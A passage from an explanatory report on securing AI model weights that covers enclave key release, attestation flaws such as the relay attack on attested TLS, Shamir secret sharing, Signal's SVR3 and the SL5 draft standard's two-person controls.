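| A machine the developer owns | Keeps the policy out of the cloud company's hands | The developer must build it securely, check attestation correctly and protect its network connection |
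| Inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* effectively requires a KMS inside the enclave for models that need protection from state-backed thieves. In the bank's deployment, putting the KMS there would remove the risk posed by the developer's administrators, but it would place the key in the bank's building, protected only by the enclave.

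The approved list can also become unsafe over time. Suppose the developer replaces a flawed version of the loader but forgets to remove its measurement from the list. An attacker can launch the old version, obtain the key with a genuine report, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

They recommend recording every use of the KMS. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a machine needs the weights. Dividing the authority's key among several holders, the subject of the next section, would give stronger protection because one corrupt administrator could no longer release it alone.

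### Relying on the attestation signature

Dividing the key protects much less against a forged attestation report. If every holder of a key share checks the same convincing forgery, they will all approve the release. The broker never sees the machine, so its decision depends on the report's signature and on whether it checks that signature properly.

Attackers have forged such signatures on real hardware. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small device on the memory bus to forge reports on Intel TDX. Later sections describe this attack and the theft of attestation keys.

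Mistakes in checking can be just as damaging. The security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves without Meta reading them, and listed 28 findings. One finding rated high severity was that Meta's software did not compare the firmware version in a report with the version in the chip's certificate. Another was that the software did not require a report to come from one of Meta's own machines.

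Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a product for running confidential software on clusters of servers, also had the second weakness. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), Contrast accepted a valid report with the right measurements from any machine. An attacker who could intercept the network traffic could therefore break a single chip in their own workshop and use its reports to impersonate a Contrast server elsewhere.

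The obvious remedy is to accept reports only from known machines. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in its October 2026 version, says Meta records chip certificates and authorised host identities in a log kept by Cloudflare. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, on the assumption that a trustworthy organisation will prevent physical attacks. Both measures help against a stranger with a compromised server, but they do little for the developer in the bank example, because the possible attacker there owns a machine that belongs on the list of known machines.

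### The relay attack on attested TLS

A genuine attestation report can still mislead if it is attached to the wrong connection. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a handshake. The two sides agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for the rest of the session, and the server proves its identity by signing with a private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the exchange so that the client can also check what software the server is running.

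Many products send the report during the handshake. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet showed that this permits a relay attack, in which a client checks a genuine enclave but encrypts its data to another machine. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, appeared at the European security conference ESORICS in September 2026.

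Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain the attack on Cocos AI, the confidential computing platform they work on:

1. The client sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, to start a connection.
2. The attacker, who controls the host, intercepts the message and forwards it to the real enclave.
3. The enclave makes a new key pair and requests a report containing SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). It returns the report inside a certificate.
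4. The attacker, who has extracted the enclave's new private key, uses it to complete the handshake with the client.
5. The client finds the correct nonce, public key, measurement and signature. It accepts the connection and sends its data, which the attacker can read.

The report proves that an enclave created the public key, but not that the enclave took part in agreeing on the session's secret. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of seven ways to tie the report to the connection. Four used a single value: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value that TLS can compute at the start of the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values. None stopped the relay, because the enclave produces its report before the keys that protect the session's data exist.

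#### How serious the flaw is

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the finding as a threat to confidential computing in general. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objected that the researchers had broken one method of using attestation, not the hardware or the attestation reports. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a different method, but the objection is right about the scope of the finding.

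The attack is also difficult where the report includes the server's public key, as in Cocos AI, because the attacker must first obtain the matching private key, which the enclave is supposed to protect. Sardar (2026) acknowledges this condition in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, but argues that attestation adds little security if it stops working as soon as that key leaks.

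An attacker may not need physical access to steal the key. Sardar and colleagues note that a poor random number generator could make the key predictable. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors had a flaw that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, although nobody has shown that this exposed an attested TLS key.

The flaw in Cocos AI, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. Sardar and colleagues compare the score with lower scores for hardware attacks, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because the relay attack needs a stolen key and a hardware attack is one way to steal it.

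How long a stolen key stays useful depends on freshness, meaning whether each attestation report is tied to the current connection. In Cocos AI, each connection uses a new key and nonce, so a stolen key exposes only one session. In Meta's Private Processing, Trail of Bits found that an attacker who stole one key could have reused the old report indefinitely and run a fake server anywhere (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta responded by adding the client's TLS nonce to every report. Sardar argued that this nonce still did not guarantee freshness, and criticised the audit for missing the relay attack because it had not used formal methods.

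The makers have responded in different ways:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, from Ultraviolet | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and published a repair plan |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published a security advisory in July 2026 |
| Private Processing, from Meta | Describes reports tied to both the client's nonce and the server's public key |
| Several software libraries from Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July 2026; moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake in September |
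| Demonstration code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body | Maintainers archived it in July 2026 |

In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Meta's combination of nonce and public key is among the seven that failed their tests. They also credit Sardar and Songbo Bu with finding a more basic mistake in Cocos AI, which could accept an AMD report that had an empty hash field and so was not tied to any connection. Ultraviolet published an advisory in August with a severity score of 9.1.

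#### Repairs

Sardar first proposed tying the report to the keys that encrypt the handshake by changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. Sardar and colleagues believe that no method working only within the handshake can tie the report to the later keys that encrypt the data, and they now urge developers to attest after the handshake, when those keys exist. Miladinovic and colleagues warn that some application data might then flow before attestation has finished.

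Gu, Chen and colleagues propose another repair, TLSLatch, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). TLSLatch attests the server's contribution to the session's shared secret and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Existing applications and TLS software need no changes.

Van Lare recommends checking the enclave before opening any session, giving it a secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. An impostor that never received the secret cannot join. The key release in the bank example is similar. The KMS encrypts the data key with a public key from the attestation report, so an attacker who relays the messages gets only ciphertext. This still depends on the CVM keeping its private key secret, because anyone who steals that key can decrypt the data key.

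### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Developers currently have to assemble a key-release system from several companies' parts. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) describes it as a way for developers to control where customers can decrypt their models. The release consists of a preview of the specification, a Python toolkit and 91 tests.

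To get the model's decryption key, the protected software first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU, and the GPU if the policy requires it, then produce evidence that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a key for encrypting the broker's reply. The broker checks that the signatures and certificates are valid, that no certificate has been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can read it. The developer can withdraw access later, but this cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

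OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. The 91 tests check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the code follows the specification, but a developer would have to test the actual machine separately.

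The standard also cannot detect a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

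## Dividing a key among holders: secret sharing and Signal's recovery system

If the developer in the bank example divides the model's key among several holders, someone who takes over the key management system can no longer release the key alone. The holders may be people, servers or companies. In a "k of n" split, any k of the n holders are enough to release the key.

A proper split gives a thief no information about the key until they have enough shares to reconstruct it. Cutting the key into pieces doesn't achieve this, because a thief who steals half of a 128-bit key has to guess only the other 64 bits, which takes at most 2^64 attempts instead of 2^128.

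### An XOR split

The simplest proper split uses exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. To divide a key K between two holders, a computer draws a random string R of the same length. One holder gets R and the other gets K ⊕ R. With a four-bit key:

K = 1011, R = 0110, K ⊕ R = 1101

0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011

Each share on its own is a random string that is consistent with all 16 possible keys. For three holders, the computer draws two random strings, R₁ and R₂, gives one to each of the first two holders, and gives the third K ⊕ R₁ ⊕ R₂.

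Every holder has to take part, so losing one share destroys the key. Giving the holders overlapping sets of pieces solves this, but the number of pieces grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it. They need 462 locks, because every group of five must be missing the key to some lock and eleven people form 462 groups of five. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

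### Shamir's threshold scheme

Shamir's solution gives each holder a single number. It works because two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through one point. For a 2 of 3 split, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. A threshold of three uses a parabola, and in general a threshold of k uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

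Suppose the secret is 42 and the computer draws 17 as the random slope:

f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

"Mod 97" means taking the remainder after division by 97. The modulus must be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. The three shares are f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93.

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by subtracting their shares to get the slope, 76 − 59 = 17, and then going back one step from the first point: 59 − 17 = 42. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so their difference of 34 also gives a slope of 17. For the first pair, a single formula does the whole job:

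f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 118 − 76 = 42

The multipliers, 2 and −1, depend only on which holders take part, and anyone can calculate them.

Now suppose a thief steals only the first share, 59. Whatever secret the thief guesses, exactly one slope makes the line pass through that point:

| Guessed secret | Slope that fits | What holder 2's share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 21 |
| 10 | 49 | 11 |
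| 42 | 17 | 76 |
| 96 | 60 | 22 |

The same is true of the other 93 possible secrets. The computer chose the slope at random, so all 97 secrets are equally likely and the thief has learned nothing about which is correct. Shamir's proof for higher thresholds works the same way, because k − 1 shares fit every possible secret, with one polynomial for each. Extra computing power does not help the thief, whereas enough of it could break ordinary encryption. The scheme needs remainders because, with ordinary whole numbers, a thief who knew that the slope was positive could rule out every secret of 59 or more.

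Splitting a 256-bit key requires a prime larger than 2^256. Each share is about as long as the secret, so developers would split the key rather than the model. Splitting 200 gigabytes of weights this way would require every holder to store about 200 gigabytes.

Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1, so that recovering the key takes 2 of 3 shares, or 3 of 5. The key then survives the loss of k − 1 shares and stays secret if k − 1 leak. A holder can have more than one share. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, the president has three, each vice-president two and each other executive one.

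### Lost, old and false shares

If one holder in the 2 of 3 split loses their share, the other two can recover the line and issue a new point, such as f(4) = 110, or 13 after taking the remainder. Withdrawing a share is harder because, as Shamir points out, a departing executive's share is withdrawn only once nobody, including the executive, can access it.

A thief might collect shares slowly, one this year and another the next. To prevent this, the holders can refresh their shares, replacing them with points on a new line that has the same secret. If the new line is 42 + 5x, the shares become 47, 52 and 57. A thief who combines the old first share with the new second one gets 2 × 59 − 52 = 66 instead of 42. The holders can refresh without anyone learning the secret by adding points from a random line that passes through the origin. Here that line is −12x, so the shares fall by 12, 24 and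 36. Refreshing helps only if the holders delete their old shares and the secret itself has not already leaked.

A dishonest holder can submit a false share. If holder 1 submits 60 instead of 59, the result is 2 × 60 − 76 = 44. The others get a useless key, but holder 1 knows the error added 2 and can subtract it to get the real key. As a common defence, whoever creates the shares publishes values that let anyone check a share without revealing the secret. For the line above, these values would be g^42 and g^17. Here g is a public number in a system where recovering 42 from g^42 is impractical with numbers as large as those used in practice. Holder 1's share is genuine if g^59 equals g^42 × g^17.

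Such checks matter even when an enclave recombines the shares. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* (2023) describes an attack on an enclave that rebuilds a signing key from encrypted Shamir shares. The shares are encrypted with AES-GCM, which normally detects tampering but loses this protection if software uses the same one-time number twice. An attacker can then flip individual bits of a share unnoticed.

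In the example above, the last bit of the share 59 is 1, so flipping it gives 58 and lowers the rebuilt key from 42 to 40. If the bit had been 0, flipping it would have raised the key by 2. The attacker can tell which happened by checking the enclave's next signature against the two possible public keys. Repeating this for each bit reveals the share, and an attacker who already holds another share can then compute the key.

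### Threshold decryption

In the methods described so far, someone eventually reassembles the key and could keep a copy. Threshold decryption avoids this because each holder uses their share to compute a partial result, and only the partial results are combined.

This works well with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the private key decrypts. In a common scheme called ElGamal, each ciphertext includes a number c, and decrypting it requires c^s, where s is the private key. Suppose s is 42, split as before, in a system where exponents wrap around at 97. Holder 1 computes c^59 and holder 2 computes c^76. Whoever needs the message combines the two with the same multipliers, 2 and −1:

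(c^59)² ÷ c^76 = c^(118 − 76) = c^42

Nobody has calculated 42 in this process, and with numbers of realistic size nobody can work it out from these results. The combined value decrypts only this ciphertext. Decrypting another requires asking the holders again, and they can refuse.

The private key does not have to exist in one place, even at the start. Each holder can draw a random line and send each of the others a different point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they have. The sums lie on a new line whose secret, the private key, no holder knows.

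Cryptocurrency wallets use similar methods to sign payments without assembling the signing key. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) mentions several such wallets, as well as Myst, a design that spreads signing and decryption over many hardware devices.

### The point of reassembly

A payment signature is a small, public result, so the holders can produce it together each time without ever combining their shares of the key. A machine that runs a model, however, needs the weights themselves. Developers encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the machine that decrypts the weights must hold the whole key.

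Threshold decryption does not change this. In the key-release system described earlier, the developer can keep the key that wraps the data key permanently divided among the holders. But combining their partial results unwraps the data key, which is then whole in the CVM's memory.

Cryptographers have methods for running AES jointly on a divided key, but each AES block would need its own joint computation, and a 200-gigabyte model contains 12.5 billion blocks. Joint decryption would also add little protection, because it outputs the decrypted weights, which an attacker wants more than the key. Keeping the weights hidden too would mean running the whole model under cryptographic protection, with the enormous overhead mentioned in the first section.

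Shamir's cheque-signing example also exposes the key briefly. The signing device accepts three executives' magnetic cards, generates a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir says the device needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets between uses. But a device that has been tampered with could keep the key during signing.

Designers can choose where to reassemble the key. If the developer's key broker collects the shares, it briefly holds the whole key, and whoever controls the broker can steal it. It is safer for each holder to check the CVM's attestation report independently and encrypt their share, or partial result, with the CVM's public key, so that only the CVM can combine them.

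From that point on, the split gives no protection against an attacker who can read the CVM's memory. The holders can refuse the next launch, but they cannot take back a data key that the bank has extracted. Refreshing the shares does not help either, because the old data key still opens any copy of the old encrypted file. A split key therefore controls who can start a model, and the enclave has to protect the model while it runs. A later section describes splitting the key to a single model capability, which has the same limit once that capability is unlocked.

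The data key also exists in one piece when someone first encrypts the weights. The machine that encrypts them already has the unencrypted weights, so the developer has to protect that machine by other means.

### Signal's SVR3

The messaging app Signal has built one of the largest systems that combine enclaves with a divided secret. Signal's servers cannot read users' messages or contacts, so users who lose their phones need another way to recover their keys. Secure Value Recovery (SVR) lets them recover the keys with a short PIN.

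A four-digit PIN is a weak secret because there are only 10,000 of them, and an attacker who can test guesses on their own computer can try them all. Software can make each guess slower, but Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* explained in 2019 that this has limits, because legitimate users also have to wait. The server must therefore limit the number of guesses, even if the attacker is a Signal employee.

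The first version of SVR relied on Intel SGX enclaves to count guesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green identified this reliance as its main weakness in *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (Cryptography Engineering, 2020). Anyone who broke SGX could get around the guess limit for every user at once.

SVR3, the third version, spreads the trust over three enclave types in three companies' clouds: Intel SGX at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP at Google, and Nitro, Amazon's own enclave system, at Amazon. Connell and colleagues, from Signal and the University of California, Berkeley, call it the first deployed key-recovery system to do so. They set the threshold at 3 of 3, so an attacker has to break all three. (Their paper writes this as t = 2, because t there is the number of clouds that can fall without exposing the secret.)

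#### How recovery works

An obvious design would store one share in each enclave and have each check the PIN. But each enclave would then hold information about the PIN, and an attacker who broke into one could work out the PIN and use it with the other two. SVR3 keeps the PIN from the enclaves altogether:

1. The user's new phone proves to Signal that it controls the account, for example with a code sent by text message.
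2. The phone connects to a server in each cloud and checks that its attestation report matches values built into the app.
3. The phone converts the PIN to a number P, disguises it with a random exponent r, and sends P^r to each enclave.
4. Each enclave raises this to its own secret key for that user, k, and returns P^(rk).
5. The phone removes r, leaving P^k. It uses the three results to unmask three shares and combines them into the user's secret.

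Steps 3 to 5 use an oblivious pseudorandom function, a protocol in which a server applies its key to an input while the input and the result stay hidden from it. The protocol does not reveal to the enclaves whether the PIN was right. They count requests and delete the user's key after a set number, u, although the user's app can renew the allowance.

If each of n clouds answers at most u requests, and each guess needs answers from k clouds, an attacker gets at most nu/k guesses, rounded down. When u is 10, the 3 of 3 arrangement allows 10 guesses. A 2 of 3 arrangement would allow 15, because the attacker could spread requests over different pairs of clouds.

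If an attacker compromises all three clouds, the PIN still gives some protection because they have to guess it. But they can then do this on their own computer, so a four-digit PIN won't delay them for long.

#### Protecting the counter

The enclaves have to count an attacker's guesses. Current server chips do not guarantee that an enclave reads the latest version of its memory (freshness), so an attacker with physical access could make some guesses, restore an old copy of memory to reset the count, and guess again.

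SVR3 deals with this by keeping each counter on several servers, which must agree before an enclave answers a request. In production, each cloud has seven servers and the system is built to withstand an attacker who rolls back two at once. Every change needs the agreement of five servers:

⌊(7 + 2) / 2⌋ + 1 = 5

Any two groups of five out of seven servers have at least three members in common. If the attacker rolls back two servers, at least one server in the overlap still has the correct count and will reject the old one. In exchange, the system can keep working after losing only two servers, while an ordinary system of seven can lose three.

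The servers also keep the data in enclave memory and never write it to disk, because a machine's operator could restore an old copy of a disk file without special hardware.

The defence has a gap on current hardware because it relies on attackers being able to restore memory only in whole pages, while newer enclaves encrypt in 16-byte blocks, which allows finer tampering. Connell and colleagues describe a software fix and estimate it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request, but the version they tested did not include it.

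#### Threat model, cost and speed

Connell and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Powers | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at Signal | Starts and stops servers and changes their software, but has no physical access | The app refuses to connect to software with an unknown measurement |
| Cloud company | Has physical access to the servers in its own cloud | The other two clouds, plus the protected counters |
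| Outside hacker | Attacks any part of the system | The need to break all three enclave types at around the same time |

If an attacker breaks an enclave through power measurements or speculative execution, the researchers treat that whole cloud as compromised and rely on the other clouds. Users also have to trust their own phones and Signal's app, whose code is public. The system does not hide who is recovering a key or when.

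Amazon both designed the Nitro enclave and runs the cloud that hosts it, so Nitro can do little to protect users from Amazon itself. For that protection, SVR3 depends on the clusters at Microsoft and Google.

The team tested a system for 10 million users, with five servers in each cloud. It cost $2,110 a month, or about a quarter of a cent per user per year. Backing up a key took 365 milliseconds on average, with about 70% of that time spent waiting for the servers and 30% on attestation. The team reports almost the same time for recovery. Delays this short would be trivial for an AI model, which needs its key only when it loads.

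### What Signal runs now

The 2024 paper reported that Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was rolling out the full system. In about June 2024, Signal announced support for production SVR3 enclaves in libsignal, its apps' shared code library, on the library's *Releases* page. By 12 March 2025, version 0.67.4 had completely removed SVR3 support, according to a copy of the release notes in Beeper's *Releases*. The notes give no reason.

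Later versions use SVR2, which Signal's documentation describes as based on SGX. SVR2 copies guess counts across several servers, as SVR3 does, but does not divide the secret between different kinds of hardware. Signal added new SVR2 enclaves in July 2025, and Beeper's copy of the notes shows updates to them in early 2026. Signal's PIN recovery therefore appears to depend on a single type of enclave again. SVR3 is still good evidence that a system using several types of enclave can be built and run cheaply, but it has no long record of use.

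Signal's newer message backups use an undivided key. *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (jimio, 2025) explains that the user's device generates a 64-character recovery key that never goes to Signal's servers, and that a user who loses the key permanently loses the backup. This avoids the problem of short PINs but makes each user a single point of failure. In June 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were posing as Signal support to trick people into giving up these keys, according to BlackBerry, which sells a rival product.

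### How much a split adds

The benefit of a split depends on the threshold and on how independent the holders are. As an illustration, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each holder, and that success against one makes success against another no more likely. The attacker breaks a 2 of 3 split by breaking exactly two holders or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

For 3 of 3, the chance is 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose that each holder is offline 5% of the time, again independently. At least two of the three are available with probability

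3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.993

while all three are available with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. The table compares these results with a single holder. Its third column adds a 1% chance of a flaw that breaks every holder at once. All the inputs are invented.

| Arrangement | Attacker gets the key, independent holders | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | Key available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10.9% | 95% |
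| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 85.7% |

Requiring two of three holders improves both secrecy and availability compared with a single holder. Requiring all three makes the key much safer but leaves it unavailable about one-seventh of the time. Signal could accept requiring all three partly because each of its holders is a cluster of servers, which should be offline far less than 5% of the time. Most users also have the secret stored on their phone and can make a new backup if a cluster fails. Signal also says it would rather lose every secret in the system than leak one.

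The shared flaw weakens the 3 of 3 arrangement most, which is the split that looks strongest. It makes a successful attack eleven times as likely and accounts for almost all the risk, so adding a fourth or fifth holder with the same flaw would barely help.

Collusion has a similar effect. If two of the three holders work for the same manager, who can order both to hand over their shares, an attacker who corrupts the manager breaks the 2 of 3 split. If the chance of that is 10%, the developer is no better off than with one holder. The 3 of 3 split still requires the remaining holder's share, so its risk rises only to 1%.

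#### How independent were SVR3's clouds?

SVR3's three clouds are more independent than three copies of one enclave would be, but they still share some weaknesses, including in their software. Signal wrote about 8,800 lines of C++ for the enclaves, and a bug in code that all three run could expose them all, regardless of who made the chips.

Signal has had such bugs in the SGX enclave that helps users find contacts, which is separate from SVR. In August 2026, CyberInsider reported that researchers at the security company V12 had found two flaws in that enclave's software. A malicious server operator could have used either one to extract the enclave's private key, and V12 did so on real hardware. Signal has fixed both. The flaws arose from how the enclave's own code handled simultaneous requests, so a different make of processor would not necessarily have stopped them.

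The hardware is not fully independent either. Intel's and AMD's server enclaves both use deterministic memory encryption without freshness, and cheap devices described in a later section have exploited this on both. An attacker would still need physical access to servers in two companies' data centres, and would also have to break Nitro. Spreading the holders over different buildings gives some protection even when their chips have the same weakness.

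Connell and colleagues assume that nobody will break all three clouds "simultaneously", meaning before Signal notices a flaw and replaces the affected enclaves. Replacement is slow because a new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach all users, and the old enclaves have to keep running until then. If nobody notices the first theft, the attacker can keep what they stole and wait for a flaw in the next cloud. Refreshing the secrets on a schedule would limit this even when no one suspects a theft.

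Finally, a single organisation, Signal, writes the software and rents all three clusters. Connell and colleagues considered using separate organisations as holders but judged reliable ones difficult and expensive to find. They rely instead on attestation to constrain Signal's staff. Juicebox, another key-recovery system they discuss, divides trust among organisations but uses only one type of secure hardware.

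#### Choosing holders for a model's key

Three enclaves in the bank's own building would make poor holders, even if their chips were different, because the bank could open all three machines. Copying the whole key to every enclave is worse, because breaking any one of them exposes it, as happened with the master key of the Secret Network, a blockchain covered later.

Holders in separate organisations would be better protected against theft and bribery, but unless they check different things, one forged attestation report could fool them all. One holder might verify the report while another confirms with the developer's staff that they planned to start the model on that machine that day, so a forged report would fool only the first.

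## Two-person control over frontier model weights: the SL5 draft standard

Enclaves and split keys block only some of the ways to steal a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38, including bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and the theft of a less protected copy. A developer who expects foreign intelligence services to try several of these also has to secure the buildings, staff and networks around the model.

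### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption of the weights; access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | All keys in a key management system; weights only on servers |
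| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; no back-up route to lost keys |

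Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available". At that level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged that it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

They agreed much less about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

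### The SL5 draft and its Weight Enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's draft standard, version 0.1, as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a later version may add controls that are missing from this one.

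The draft assumes an attacker with years to work, up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The main intended user is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet. If it also sold access, it would need a copy on another network, and an attacker could target that copy instead.

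The isolated system, called the SL5 Network, has no outside connections. It contains zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to their weights, for example to train or run them. Researchers work in the rest of the network and send requests across a controlled boundary. Only tested and signed code can run inside a Weight Enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

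A Weight Enclave is an isolated network zone in a single building. It belongs to the laboratory that operates it and depends on walls, guards, separate cabling and rules for staff. A processor enclave, despite the similar name, is a hardware feature that protects data from whoever operates the machine.

The draft also requires AI accelerators inside the zone to block the host's access to their memory, encrypt the links between chips and attest to the software they run. An attacker who got into the zone would then still have to defeat the chip's own protections. Current products only partly meet these requirements.

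Chip makers mostly exclude physical attacks on running machines from their threat models, so the draft tries to keep attackers away from the machines. Weight Enclaves sit inside "Red Zones", rooms built to US standards for handling secret intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five staff clearances needs an escort. These rules make it harder for a lone technician to fit a device to a memory slot, but they do not stop two technicians working together.

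The draft also requires tamper protection for every part of the accelerators that holds unencrypted data, including the computing cores. Each laboratory can choose the mechanism, and one option the draft suggests is a chip that erases its secrets when it detects tampering. To prevent eavesdroppers from reconstructing data from radio emissions, metal-shielded racks must weaken the emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

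### Two approvals or two shares

The draft's dual authorization rule requires two people to approve certain actions. Each laboratory chooses the actions, with emphasis on those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest clearance. The draft allows enforcement through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", and these two options give quite different protection.

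In a simple approval workflow, Alice asks to use a key and Bob approves. A server checks that both have agreed and then releases the key. The server or a connected system stores the whole key, and software enforces the need for Bob's approval. With split knowledge, Alice and Bob each hold a share of the key, and nobody can use it until both contribute their shares.

The difference matters most if the thief is the administrator of the approval system, or someone who has taken over that administrator's account:

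| What the administrator tries | Simple approval workflow | Key split between Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Resets Bob's password and approves in his name | Succeeds | Fails if Bob keeps his share on a device the administrator cannot reach |
| Changes the number of approvals from two to one | Succeeds | Fails, because one share is still not enough |
| Copies the key from the server or a backup | Succeeds if the server can export it | Fails, because the server has no whole key |
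| Shows Bob a false description of the request | Succeeds if Bob believes it | Succeeds if Bob believes it |
| Alters the software that combines the shares | Does not apply | Succeeds the next time Alice and Bob use the key |

A laboratory can strengthen a two-person approval workflow by also requiring two people to approve changes to the approval system itself. It can also keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that acts only on digital signatures from both approvers. An administrator could then not gain use of the key by resetting a password, and would have to break the device or change its rules.

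A laboratory with a split key still needs workflows, because many dangerous actions do not involve decryption. Someone might raise the limit on outgoing data, add a name to the list of cleared staff or approve new code for the Weight Enclave. A split key has no effect on the first two, but it can help with the third if the laboratory splits the key that signs approved code.

Neither method stops Alice and Bob from colluding. NIST suggests rotating the people who share the duty, which makes it harder for a thief to know whom to bribe.

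### Who looks after the keys

The draft gives little guidance on who should hold the keys. It has no separate entry for SC-12, NIST's control on creating and managing keys, and mentions it only in connection with code signing. Under the NIST text, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations manage keys according to requirements they define themselves. A laboratory could therefore follow the draft without splitting the key to its weights.

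A separate control, SC-28(3), requires each accelerator to store its keys in a secure component that the host cannot read. This protects a key once it is on the chip but doesn't determine who can release it to the chip. Later versions of the standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US defence baseline that also includes dual authorization according to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*.

NIST's and RAND's guidance conflict on how to recover lost keys. NIST's discussion of SC-12(1), reproduced in *SC*, describes keeping spare keys in escrow as common practice. RAND's SL5 measures rule out any alternative way to retrieve a key. Keeping a whole key in escrow would defeat the purpose of splitting it, because a thief would need only that copy. A 2-of-3 split makes such a copy unnecessary, since any two shares can recover the key if the third is lost.

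### Limiting how fast data can leave

An attacker who gets past the key controls and can read the decrypted weights inside a Weight Enclave still has to get them out. The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that copying a model would take too long even if nobody noticed.

RAND says that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link:

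8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

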